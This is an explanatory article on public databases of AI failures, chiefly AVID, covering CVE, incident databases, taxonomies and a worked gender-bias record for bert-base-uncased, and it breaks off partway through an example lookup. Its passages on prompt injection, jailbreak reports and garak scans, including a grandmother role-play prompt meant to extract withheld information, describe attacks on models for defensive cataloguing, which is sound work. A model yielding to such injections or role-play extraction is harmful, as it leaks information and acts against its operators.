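# Open databases of AI failures, benchmarks and evaluation results

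## What an open database of AI failures is, and where the idea came from

An open database of AI failures is a public collection of records of how AI models, and the products around them, fail. A complete record would identify the model, describe the failure, give the evidence, point to a test that detects the failure and list measures that reduce it. The fullest statement of this aim comes from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which a small group opened to the public in January 2023 and rebuilt in 2026. Several newer projects supply parts of such a database, mainly test scores and test code.

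The need is clearest for people who build on models they did not train. Suppose a developer wants to add a chatbot to a shop's website. She can download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) are public, and run it on her own machines. Or she can pay for an API model, which stays on its provider's computers and which customers reach only through the provider's interface. Either way, she takes on faults she did not create. She would like to know which faults other people have found, how they measured them and what she can do about them. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives a similar example, in which an engineer who adopts bert-base-uncased, a small open language model from Google, benefits from knowing its bias scores.

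Measuring a failure usually requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark BBQ, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and a model that relies on stereotypes tends to pick the wrong answers. A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number, such as the share of questions it gets right. An evaluation harness, such as Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the software that sends the questions to the model, collects the answers and applies the metric. A mitigation is anything that makes the failure rarer or less harmful, such as further training, a filter on the outputs, or a limit on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

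### Software vulnerabilities, incidents, AI failures and evaluation results

Public discussion often runs together four kinds of record that rest on different evidence and call for different responses.

A software vulnerability is a weakness in program code that an attacker can exploit. For example, CVE-2024-10830 is a "path traversal" flaw in DB-GPT, an open-source framework for applications that combine language models with databases. Such flaws let an attacker reach files outside the folder that the program is supposed to expose. An attacker can exploit the flaw even if the language model works as intended, and programmers can fix it by changing the code.

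An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. Incident 1697 on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Nothing in the description suggests the reader malfunctioned. The harm came from the person using it, so a better model would not have prevented it.

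A reported AI failure concerns the behaviour of the model itself. For example, a December 2022 record (AVID, 2022) describes gender bias in how bert-base-uncased completes sentences. One piece of evidence uses HONEST, a metric that counts hurtful completions, and the other uses WinoBias, a dataset that shows whether a model ties occupations to a gender. The failure involves no attacker or particular victim, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

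An evaluation result is the score of one model on one benchmark under stated settings. For example, an entry from March 2026 in AVID's *Database* covers a run of gpt-5-nano, an OpenAI model available through an API, on BBQ. Such a score counts as a failure only if somebody decides it is unacceptable, and a score that is acceptable for a tool that drafts advertisements may not be for one that screens job applicants.

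The same fault can appear under more than one of these headings. GPT Academic, an open-source tool for working with scientific papers, had a plugin that let an attacker run code on the host computer through prompt injection, which means feeding the model text that it treats as an instruction. The flaw was a software weakness that depended on how a language model behaves, and it has both a CVE number (CVE-2024-10954) and an AVID number (AVID-2026-R0018).

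### The model from computer security

The idea of a shared failure database comes from computer security, where a public system for recording flaws has existed since 1999. The US nonprofit MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability one identifier. The person who found a flaw, the company that must repair it and the customers who must install the repair can use the identifier to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to the CVE entry, chiefly a severity score and a list of the affected products. A company's scanning software can compare that list with the programs installed on its machines and flag those that need an update. The NVD dates from 2005, according to ITPro (2026), and now adds details only to CVEs that meet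 certain criteria.

MITRE also maintains two catalogues of attack methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning and includes case studies. Both give defenders a common vocabulary for what an attacker does, rather than listing flaws in particular products.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued for extending this system to AI before AVID existed. According to the paper, developers use machine learning where they cannot write down rules for everything a system will meet. They therefore cannot list in advance all the ways in which real inputs will differ from the training data, and motivated attackers will keep looking for more. Because developers cannot prevent every failure, they have to be ready to deal with failures as they turn up, and a public database modelled on CVE would let them learn from each other's.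 The paper expected that developers could use labelled examples in a standard format directly to improve the detectors that catch bad inputs. Even without usable data, seeing a new class of failure would prompt developers to look for it in their own systems.

The limits of this analogy have shaped what came later. The CVE programme counts something as a vulnerability only if somebody can exploit it, which excludes a model that is biased or unreliable in ordinary use. One demonstration is also enough to prove that code contains a path traversal flaw, but a language model can give a bad answer on one run and a good one on the next, so a single bad output proves little about how often the failure happens. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) raises this objection to using CVE for AI. It adds that a system that keeps learning may need repeated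 assessment, where a conventional program needs a patch. It proposes a dedicated database with fields for the model, the severity and the mitigation, and illustrates this with a worked case on two commercial cloud services. The objection seems right, but it is a reason to record different information about AI failures. It does not weaken the case for keeping what is probably the most useful part of the CVE system, a stable public identifier for each known problem.

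### AVID's first release

AVID took up the idea with a wider notion of vulnerability. Its founding announcement, Sasikanth's *Hello World!*, listed fairness, robustness, privacy, reliability and alignment among the respects in which models can be vulnerable, and promised a single classification scheme for all of them. It also promised that the AVID community would itself evaluate models and datasets and responsibly disclose its findings to the parties concerned. According to *AI Vulnerability Database*, the entry for AVID in a catalogue of tools kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), AVID was to hold measurements, benchmarks and any available mitigations for each kind of harm, and to evaluate models that were either open-source or accessible through APIs.

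According to AVID's *2023 in review*, a small group built the website and compiled the first records during the 2022 holiday season, and the site went live in January 2023. The earliest records therefore have 2022 in their identifiers, although they only became public in 2023. Co-founder Subho Majumdar wrote in *Introducing AVID v0.1* that the database contained 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In AVID's usage, a vulnerability record describes a recurring way of failing, and a report documents one occurrence of it with evidence.

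The first five reports all concern social bias in three small language models (bert-base-uncased, xlm-roberta-base and gpt-neo-125M), as do three of the 13 vulnerability records. The other ten records read like incidents, including the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the security robot that drove into a fountain, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. So the first release did not follow its own distinction between a recurring failure mode and a single event, and most of its vulnerability records had no measurement that another person could repeat.

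Growth was slower than planned. AVID's parent organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, became a recognised US nonprofit in April 2023, and according to the OECD's entry, AVID planned to release version 1 by the end of that summer. AVID's own month-by-month account of 2023 lists workshops, a red-teaming event (in which participants try to make models misbehave), a software kit and links to outside testing tools, but no version 1. AVID did add 27 more vulnerability records that year. Sixteen cover attacks and security weaknesses, such as getting malware past an AI detector. Eight again read like incidents, including one in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray. The other three are about ChatGPT. The total has stayed at 40 since.

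The survey *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts the same 40 and places AVID among sources that play a role similar to CVE's. The two do have similar purposes, but CVE covers far more, adding tens of thousands of entries a year. The survey also describes AVID as covering only the development phase, not deployed systems. This seems inconsistent with AVID's entries on the Uber crash and the bear spray incident.

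### How a failure database differs from an incident database

The overlap with incidents matters because a well-known incident database, the AI Incident Database, already existed. It collects real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes how it was modelled on incident databases in aviation and computer security, and how its editors review submissions before adding them. Aviation investigators write up accidents and near misses so that other airlines can avoid repeating them.

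According to its own description, AVID differs from the AI Incident Database in two ways. It records failures in reproducible detail, down to the specific model or dataset, and it sorts them by a finer classification meant for practical use. It also distinguishes itself from ATLAS, which covers deliberate attacks, by including failures that nobody caused on purpose.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) independently criticises existing incident repositories for relying on media coverage and voluntary submissions, with no robust way to take in technical information. A news story about a chatbot that insulted a customer seldom gives the model version, settings or full prompt, which a developer needs to check whether her own system would do the same. However, incident records show that harm occurred outside a laboratory, which a benchmark score cannot do. A regulator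 deciding where to intervene may learn more from these records than from measurements, although measurements are more useful to a developer choosing a model.

AVID's *Introduction* to its database presents the project as a bridge between the NVD, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. It lists three groups expected to benefit: developers choosing what to build on, communities that want to contest a harmful system, and regulators who want to see where the greatest harms come from. There is little evidence of such use. The OECD's catalogue invites people to submit examples of how they have used each tool, and it shows none for AVID. This is only weak evidence that AVID goes unused, since most users of a free website never fill in such a form.

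### The change of scope in 2026

AVID began by covering any machine-learning model, dataset or system. In 2026 it narrowed this to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can take on many different tasks and the products that developers build from them. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, lists what now falls within its scope:

- open-weight generative models
- systems available only through a provider, including assistants such as ChatGPT and interfaces for programmers
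- developer tools and libraries
- complete applications and agents, including systems of several agents

The stated reason is that many serious failures now arise in the system around the model. The announcement is undated, but the latest records that match its description are from 4 March 2026, which suggests the release came that month. Records from before 2025 remain in the database, with a note that they belong to the older, broader scope.

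The release added 277 reports and no vulnerability records. AVID has paused creating vulnerability records because it believes the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. These records were the part of the design closest to CVE, and without them readers have no record showing that twenty separate reports describe one underlying problem.

The contents changed too. AVID started with gender bias in small language models, but by number of entries it had become mostly a security resource. Of the first 251 reports with 2026 numbers, 93 carry a CVE identifier, so the flaws were already on the public list. Another 88 come from scans of a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with garak, an open-source program that sends a model batches of prompts designed to make it fail. A further 66 describe jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and prompt injections. Later in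 March, AVID also added runs of BBQ, a bias benchmark, for gpt-5-nano and several open-weight models.

Other projects work on parts of the task that AVID covers thinly. Every Eval Ever offers a common format for evaluation results, so that people can view scores from different harnesses and leaderboards side by side. Evaluation Cards addresses how to document evaluations and present them to readers. The inspect_evals project maintains shared benchmark code for Inspect AI, and AVID's BBQ runs used that code. *FLARE-AI* (2026) addresses flaw reporting and lists the existing places to send a report, including AVID, the AI Incident Database, and the forms that Google and Anthropic run for their own products.

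The common argument for these efforts is that pooled records make evaluation more transparent, more reproducible and cheaper. AVID states the first two as its aim but does not promise lower costs. The argument for lower costs is that a developer who can rely on a published score does not have to pay to produce it again. Whether she can rely on it depends on how fully the record describes how the score was obtained.

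## How a single failure is recorded

AVID stores each failure in a fixed set of fields, so a reader knows where to look for the model's name or the test result. Reports and vulnerability records share most of these fields, but only reports contain numbers. Each vulnerability record links to the reports about it. AVID's older documentation compares this arrangement to the AI Incident Database, where several reports can belong to one incident.

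### The fields and what a reader can check with them

The table follows the field descriptions published by AVID, plus one later addition under "Impact".

| Field | What it holds | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A short account of the failure | Whether it matches something she has seen herself |
| Problem type | The kind of source (such as a test of a language model, or a CVE entry), the report type and a one-line statement of the problem | How much evidence to expect |
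| Affected artifacts | The developer, the deployer, and the name and type of each dataset, model or system | Whether she uses the same thing |
| Metrics (reports only) | The metric's name, its results and the detection method, meaning the rule for deciding that a result is bad enough to flag | Whether the numbers support the description |
| References | Links to articles or code, screenshots, free text | Whether the original evidence supports the record |
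| Impact | Codes from AVID's taxonomy and, in newer records, a severity score | What sort of harm the reporter had in mind |
| Credit | The people or organisations that found the failure | Whom to ask, and whether they had a stake in the result |

The documentation lists only a name and a type under affected artifacts, and does not mention a separate field for a version. A reporter can include the version in the name instead. The May 2025 entries on AVID's database page, for example, identify one OpenAI model as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The March 2026 BBQ entry gives only gpt-5-nano, so a reader cannot tell from it whether OpenAI has changed the model since.

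A record can omit the underlying model. Giskard, a company that makes testing software, prints two complete AVID reports in a tutorial. They concern a chatbot that answers questions about a climate report and runs on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Giskard's software fills in the artifact as "Climate Change Question Answering" and leaves the developer and deployer blank. The company then adds OpenAI by hand as the developer, but neither report names the model. A search for faults in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would miss reports like these.

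Newer AVID records contain more than the older documentation describes. The impact field used to hold only AVID's own taxonomy codes, but a record on a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, also has an entry for CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws (AVID, 2026). CVSS rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage follows, so it is little help with a biased model.

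Some records of ordinary software flaws now also explain why the flaw belongs in a database about AI. One flaw in the programming library Gradio let an attacker plant formulas in spreadsheet files that the software saved. AVID (2026) explains that it included the flaw because people use Gradio to build demonstrations of AI models. The case for including a flaw in GitLab seems weaker, since most of what people build with it has nothing to do with AI, but readers can judge for themselves because the record states the reason.

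### The four types of report

AVID's *Base Classes* sorts reports into four types, by how much quantitative evidence they contain, and AVID's current database page keeps the same definitions:

- An Issue is a qualitative finding from one sample or a handful. AVID-2023-R0002, in which ChatGPT linked the wrong authors to papers, is an Issue.
- An Advisory is a qualitative finding from several incidents. One example is AVID-2023-R0001, on ChatGPT's failure to follow lexical constraints (instructions about which words to use).
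- A Measurement is a quantitative result with its data and metric, such as the 2026 runs of BBQ.
- A Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or a statistical test has marked as critical. All five of the 2022 bias reports are Detections.

The order does not reflect how serious or certain a failure is. AVID files its CVE entries as Advisories, so the path traversal flaw in DB-GPT ranks below a BBQ score, even though a single demonstration is enough to prove the flaw. The definition of an Advisory also fits CVE entries poorly, because a CVE entry normally describes one flaw, not several incidents.

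### How a Measurement becomes a Detection

The simpler method is to set a fixed threshold and count any result beyond it as a Detection. One example is the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, suggest it as a possible target for a hiring tool. Suppose a screening model shortlists 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, below 0.80, so the report is a Detection. If the model shortlisted 51 women, the ratio would be 0.85 and the report would remain a Measurement.

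A ratio can fall below the threshold by chance. If the model shortlisted five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be 0.60. That is well below the threshold, but a difference of two people could easily be luck.

A statistical test deals with this problem by estimating how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if there were no real difference. Suppose a model completes 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 about men, and a hurtful word appears in 40 of the sentences about women and 20 of those about men. The rates are 4% and 2%, and the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 0.76 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point difference by 0.76 gives a z value of about 2.6. A difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.009), so it counts as a Detection at the usual 5% cut-off.

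The result depends heavily on the number of sentences. With 200 sentences of each kind and the same two rates, z falls to about 1.2 and p rises to 0.24, so the report stays a Measurement. With 100,000 of each kind, rates of 2.2% and 2.0% would produce a Detection (p ≈ 0.002), although few users would notice such a gap. A Detection of this kind therefore means only that a difference probably exists, which is less than AVID's word "critical" suggests.

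Some records omit the threshold that the tester applied. Giskard's two reports are both labelled as Detections by "Static Threshold". One stores a count of three failing samples and the other a count of one, so a single failure was presumably enough to meet the threshold. Neither report includes the threshold itself or the number of samples tried, and the detection method gives only the name and version of Giskard's scanner.

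### A worked example: AVID-2022-V001

AVID published this vulnerability record on 23 December 2022. It concerns bert-base-uncased, a masked language model, which Google trained to guess a missing word from the words on both sides. According to the record, the model's completions show significant gender bias and perpetuate negative stereotypes of women. The taxonomy codes place the failure under ethics and group fairness. The record credits Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model. It lists Hugging Face as the deployer and leaves the developer field blank.

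Of the two attached reports, AVID-2022-R0001 uses HONEST and AVID-2022-R0003 uses WinoBias. Neither title explains the calculation, but the code behind AVID's web tool *Report AI Vulnerability Research* once included both tests. A template sentence in that code, with a blank for the model's name, matches the description in R0003 word for word. AVID therefore probably used the same method for the 2022 reports.

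In HONEST, a language model fills the gap in sentences like "The woman works as a ___", and a program checks each completion against a list of hurtful words. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy built templates for six languages and found that language models completed a sentence with a hurtful word 4.3% of the time. AVID's version tests whether the rate differs between sentences about women and men. It applies the test of two proportions described above separately to each of ten categories of hurtful word, including crime, prostitution and derogatory words.

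If a model had no bias and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. AVID doesn't mention a correction for this in its explanation of the method. The tool's stock description of a HONEST finding also refers to significant bias in "one lexical category". R0001 is weak evidence if it rests on one category out of ten with a p-value just under 0.05. Multiple testing is not a concern if the p-value was tiny, so readers need the p-value to judge the finding.

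AVID's WinoBias test hides a pronoun in a sentence that mentions an occupation, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to a male and a female one:

bias = 2 × (male / (male + female) − 0.5)

The bias score ranges from −1 (always female) to +1 (always male), with 0 for an even split. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, the male share is 0.75 and the bias score is 0.5. The program averages this score over all sentences and tests whether the average differs from zero.

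The tool's WinoBias output includes the z value and the p-value but not the average bias or the number of sentences, so a reader cannot work out how large the bias was. For example, if the standard deviation across sentences is 0.4 for both models, a model with an average bias of 0.1 over 1,600 sentences and a model with an average bias of 0.5 over 64 sentences both have z = 10. Their stored results would look the same, although the second model is five times as biased.

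### Is the record accurate, and could somebody repeat the tests?

AVID's documentation uses V001 as its main example but gets the evidence wrong. It attaches reports R0001 and R0002, and says they measure bias in V001's model with different metrics and datasets. R0002 is about another model, xlm-roberta-base, and uses HONEST, as R0001 does. The live record correctly lists R0001 and R0003. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the mistaken pairing. The error is small and easy to find, because anyone who looks up R0002 sees the wrong model's name.

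Repeating the tests is harder. For the WinoBias report, AVID (2022) provides the following:

- **Model:** the name bert-base-uncased and a reference to its page on Hugging Face, but no revision. Hugging Face lets the owner of a model replace its files, so the name alone does not fix which files AVID tested.
- **Prompts:** the names of two datasets, sasha/wino_bias_cloze1 and sasha/wino_bias_cloze2, again without a revision.
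- **Code:** a reference to a WinoBias evaluation for masked language models, with no version of the software.
- **Result:** the word "significantly", with no score, p-value, number of sentences or threshold on the page.

AVID's data model has a metrics field for the missing numbers, but the web page does not display it. The vulnerability record's own references section is empty.

So a reader could download the model and both datasets, apply the formula and get a number, but there is no published number on the page to compare it with. AVID also offers both tests in a web app called Plug-and-Play Bias Detection, but a result from the app would have the same problem. *Base Classes* describes reports as "potentially" more reproducible than vulnerability records, depending on their references. R0003 is more reproducible than V001 in this sense, but it doesn't give complete instructions.

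### What a sentence-completion score shows about harm

A repeatable result may still not measure what its title describes. R0003's title refers to "profession bias reinforcing gender stereotypes", but AVID's formula measures whether the model favors male pronouns overall. Suppose half the sentences in a test set are about carpenters and half are about nurses. A model that gives the male pronoun a 90% share for carpenters and a 10% share for nurses stereotypes heavily, but its biases of +0.8 and −0.8 average out to zero, so AVID's test doesn't flag it. The test does flag a model that gives the male pronoun a 75% share in every sentence, with a score of 0.5, although that model treats the two occupations identically.

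de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) separate these two kinds of bias on the WinoBias task. They call a general preference for one gender "skew" and the matching of gender to occupation "stereotype". Across the models they tested without modification, more of one tended to go with less of the other. One of their two methods for reducing bias removed skew at the expense of stereotype. A developer who used it to improve her result on AVID's WinoBias test could therefore make the problem in the report's title worse.

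*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Sadeque, 2025) provides further evidence that BERT has absorbed gender bias. It introduces a metric called MALoR, applies it to BERT and related models, and tests a way to reduce the bias it finds. This makes V001 more likely to describe something real about the model. But MALoR also uses the probabilities of words in a gap, so it shares a basic limitation with HONEST and WinoBias.

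Gap-filling scores are of limited use because few people use bert-base-uncased to fill gaps. Developers usually train it further for another task, such as sorting job applications or detecting abusive comments. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue for "extrinsic" metrics, which measure how a person's gender affects a model's performance on an actual task. For a system that sorts applications, this would mean comparing its decisions on men and women with similar qualifications. The base model's bias is still relevant, because classifiers built on BERT models often show gender bias even after developers balance the gender terms in the extra training data. But a gap-filling score does not show how much bias will remain in a given product, or whom it will hurt. Some of these scores also change when a tester rewords the sentences without altering their meaning.

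The record also doesn't help an engineer choose between models, because a model without a record may be worse than one with a record. HyperAI's *Hurtful Sentence Completion On Honest En* lists five English-language results that it attributes to the HONEST paper. Lower scores are better, and BERT-base has the lowest at 1.19, compared with 2.38 for RoBERTa-base and 3.33 for BERT-large. None of the five 2022 reports covers RoBERTa-base, so an engineer who saw AVID's record and switched to it from BERT-base would have picked a model with twice the score. The findings are compatible, since the HONEST score counts hurtful completions and AVID's test compares the two genders.

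These weaknesses are common in the field. Delobelle and colleagues reviewed 146 papers that propose bias measures for language technology. They checked whether each paper gave the information needed to act on a result: why the measure exists, what it counts as bias, its range and ideal value, where it applies, and how reliable it is. Much of this was unclear or missing, especially the intended use and the reliability. V001 has similar gaps. The record omits which products the result should matter for, although AVID's formula does make the range and ideal value of the WinoBias score clear.

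Delobelle and colleagues contrast such measures with a case in which a finding led to action. Amazon began work in 2014 on a system to screen CVs and found that it ranked women lower. The company first edited the program, then stopped using it to rank candidates, and kept a much reduced version for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Nobody outside Amazon knows exactly how it measured the bias, but the finding concerned the system's intended job and showed who was at risk, for example applicants from women's colleges. Delobelle and colleagues add that because Amazon kept the results private, applicants could not withdraw and regulators could not step in.

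One reason to publish measurements even when they are flawed is that other people can find the mistakes if they can see how the evaluation works. A flawed evaluation can still be "transparent and reproducible", the standard Majumdar set for AVID. For example, readers can see the difference between skew and stereotype in the WinoBias test only because AVID wrote down its formula.

In one Giskard report, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that the climate chatbot contradicted itself in three pairs of answers. In one pair, the chatbot first answers that climate change will harm food security. When then asked why the climate report "suggests" that food security will improve, it replies that some high-latitude regions may see gains but that the overall effect has been negative. GPT-4 counted this as a contradiction. A reader could reasonably disagree and reduce the count to two, but only because the Giskard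 report includes the full answers.

This defence is strong for Giskard's report and much weaker for R0003, whose page shows neither outputs nor scores. Even with better documentation, the defence would be limited, because repeating a gap-filling test confirms the number without showing that it predicts harm. An engineer who plans to build on bert-base-uncased should probably treat V001 as a reason to test her own finished classifier on pairs of texts that differ only in the person's gender, rather than as a reason to reject the model.

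## How failures are classified and linked to benchmarks and mitigations

AVID has more than 300 records, and people describe similar failures in different words. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues note in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) that when a model presents something false as fact, IBM's catalogue of AI risks uses "hallucination" and NIST uses "confabulation". An engineer who searches for one word misses the records that use the other. A taxonomy, or classification scheme for failures or harms, solves this if both sets of records have the same code.

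Codes also help people see gaps. If a database has 100 records on jailbreaks and none on leaks of private data, either models rarely leak data or few people have looked.

### AVID's two views

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways to classify a failure. The effect view is for auditors who want to know what can go wrong with a system. It has three domains (security, ethics and performance), divided into coded categories and subcategories. The lifecycle view is for developers who want to know which part of their work a risk belongs to. It has six stages: business understanding (L01), data understanding (L02), data preparation (L03), model development (L04), evaluation (L05) and deployment (L06). These follow CRISP-DM, a standard description of data-mining projects.

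Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a good example, because its failure had both a security cause and an ethical effect. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 it began to post racist messages after users fed it abuse. AVID's *Schema* gives the record of this failure four codes:

- S0601, Ingest Poisoning (somebody corrupted the data that the system took in)
- E0101, Group Fairness
- E0301, Toxicity
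- L06, Deployment

The record therefore appears in searches for both attacks and toxic output. The totals for the three domains can also exceed the number of records.

The lifecycle codes on some recent records are less informative. AVID (2026) assigns L05, Evaluation, to two tests of the open-weight model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, one for toxicity and one for whether the model will repeat code for attacking a database. The code seems to mark the stage at which somebody ran the test, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether the toxicity came from the training data or from a later stage.

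Some records have no effect code. In one test, the scanning program garak tried to extract information the model should withhold by asking it to play a grandmother. The model passed only 2 of 10 attempts, but AVID (2026) leaves the record's domain and subcategory blank. An auditor who filters by domain would miss this record but find garak's toxicity test, which the model passed 23 times out of 25.

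### From one compulsory taxonomy to a library

In the original AVID, every record had codes from AVID's own taxonomy. The 2026 release made that taxonomy one of several in a library, and users can now classify the same records by CVSS severity score, by MITRE ATLAS attack technique or by a scheme of their own. Majumdar's reason is that no single scheme covers everything that can go wrong, especially in such a young field. Security teams think in terms of CVSS scores, policy teams in terms of regulatory categories and machine-learning engineers in terms of lifecycle stages.

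The library uses the format of MISP, an open-source platform on which security teams share information about threats. *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) describes it as a simple structure for writing "triple tags" in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each tag consists of a namespace (the taxonomy it comes from), a predicate (the broad category) and a value (the subcategory). For example, the toxicity tag for Tay could be avid-effect:ethics:E0301, with "avid-effect" as the namespace. A hospital could write its own taxonomy file and add a tag such as hospital:patient-safety:wrong-dose to the same record without changing AVID's tags.

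AVID already used this format in its documentation before 2026 and invited people to contribute taxonomies from their own fields. The main change in 2026 was to the status of AVID's own codes.

An organisation that already sorts its risks by another scheme can contribute to AVID without learning AVID's own, but this makes counts harder to compare. If one contributor uses only ATLAS techniques and another uses only AVID's codes, nobody can count the records on toxicity without translating one scheme into the other. CVSS scores don't help, because they measure severity and don't identify the type of failure.

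Translating between taxonomies can also change the numbers a lot. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorted the same 2,863 risks by two taxonomies. Under MIT's, "discrimination and toxicity" made up 44% of the risks. Under Google DeepMind's, the closest category made up more than 62%. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for faults in the model itself, so some of those risks ended up under toxicity. Someone comparing two databases that each used one of these taxonomies could mistake a difference between the taxonomies for a difference in how models fail.

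Because the AI Incident Database applies a shared scheme, one of MIT's taxonomies, to its incidents, it can count 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. AVID can't reliably count its records by domain while some of them have none. It could probably have kept most of both advantages by requiring one of its three domains on every record and leaving all other codes optional.

### IBM's links from risks to tests and controls

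A code identifies the type of failure in a record, but readers also need to know how to test for that failure and what to do about it. IBM's AI Risk Atlas and the software built on it, AI Atlas Nexus (formerly Risk Atlas Nexus), are meant to link types of failure to tests and mitigations.

Each entry in IBM's atlas of AI risks describes a risk, explains why it is a concern, gives a public example where one exists and lists related entries in other catalogues. The 2025 version groups risks by whether they originate in the input (chiefly the training data), during inference (when the model is in use), in the output or outside the technology. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists a further group for risks from agents. IBM also marks each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it. One entry, "Incorrect risk testing", covers metrics that measure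 the wrong thing. It would apply to a stereotype test that measures only a model's overall preference for male pronouns.

Nexus stores these risks in a knowledge graph, a network of entries with labelled links between them. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with nine taxonomies. In the paper's example, a user describes a planned medical chatbot that assesses symptoms and gives advice. She chooses a taxonomy and a language model, and the model picks out the risks that seem relevant. If she selects "Confabulation", Nexus displays NIST's definition and lists matching risks from other taxonomies, related benchmarks and related controls.

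The controls are either detectors or recommended actions. A detector is a program that runs alongside the AI system and flags bad inputs or outputs. One example is IBM's Granite Guardian, which covers risks including social bias and prompt injection. A recommended action is a step for the organisation to take, and IBM drew these from NIST's risk management framework. IBM also added BenchmarkCards, a set of standard benchmark descriptions that it developed with the University of Notre Dame, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *University of Notre Dame and IBM Research build tools for AI governance*.

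This is the closest any of these projects comes to linking a failure with both a test and a remedy. But the links are between general categories, and IBM's package page for *AI Atlas Nexus* describes them as "proposed". There is little evidence that they help anyone. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to the online demonstration, positive informal feedback and interest from customers of an IBM product, but no test of whether the language model picks the right risks.

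### MIT's lists of risks and mitigations

The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader than IBM's atlas. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reviews existing lists of AI risks, copies their entries into one database, and sorts them in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

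The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version with over 1,700, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* gives the figure as 1,725 from 74 documents. These numbers measure how much people have written about AI risk. For example, two documents that warn of biased hiring tools can produce two entries, even if no model has failed in that way.

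MIT's companion database covers mitigations. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice and a proposed Californian law. They sorted 815 into four categories and 23 subcategories, and could not place the other 16. NIST's profile was the largest source, with 203 mitigations.

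This database is hard to use for someone who starts from a particular failure. Saeri and colleagues describe extracting an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, but not the risk it addresses, although that information was often available. According to their table, seven of the 13 documents explicitly match mitigations to risks, and those seven supplied 539 of the 831 entries (65%). The team tried grouping mitigations by risk, but found that more of them fitted a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure is technical or organisational.

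Many entries are also beyond an individual developer's control. About 30% concern governance and oversight, such as a company's board structure or its protection for whistleblowers. Others are too vague to follow. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" for different actions by different people, so a developer told to do red teaming must still decide most of the details.

MIT has since begun to connect its datasets. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) presents a web tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents on the same subject side by side. The initiative calls the tool a research prototype. It now also lists mitigations and expert assessments among the tool's contents, but not benchmarks or the scores of particular models.

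### One lookup, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to use Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 in a customer-service chatbot and worries that it will insult people. She needs to identify the harm, find a test for it, look up the model's score, choose a mitigation, and check that the mitigation worked on this model.

When a chatbot insults a customer, the harm is easy to identify. AVID has the code E0301 for toxicity, and MIT's Domain Taxonomy has a subdomain for exposure to toxic content. IBM's atlas has an entry called "Spreading toxicity", but it covers a different problem, people deliberately using a model to produce hateful content, and this is clear only from the definition.

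For the test, she follows the code to the AVID report on Kimi mentioned above, AVID-2026-R0129. The report is based on a garak test called atkgen.Tox, which automatically generates prompts meant to provoke toxic replies. A separate model then classifies each reply as toxic or not. The prompts can differ from one run to the next, so the test is not quite a benchmark in the usual sense.

In the same report, Kimi passed 23 of 25 attempts (92%). With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is wide, from about 1% to 26%. The prompts were attacks, so the failure rate for ordinary customers is probably lower.

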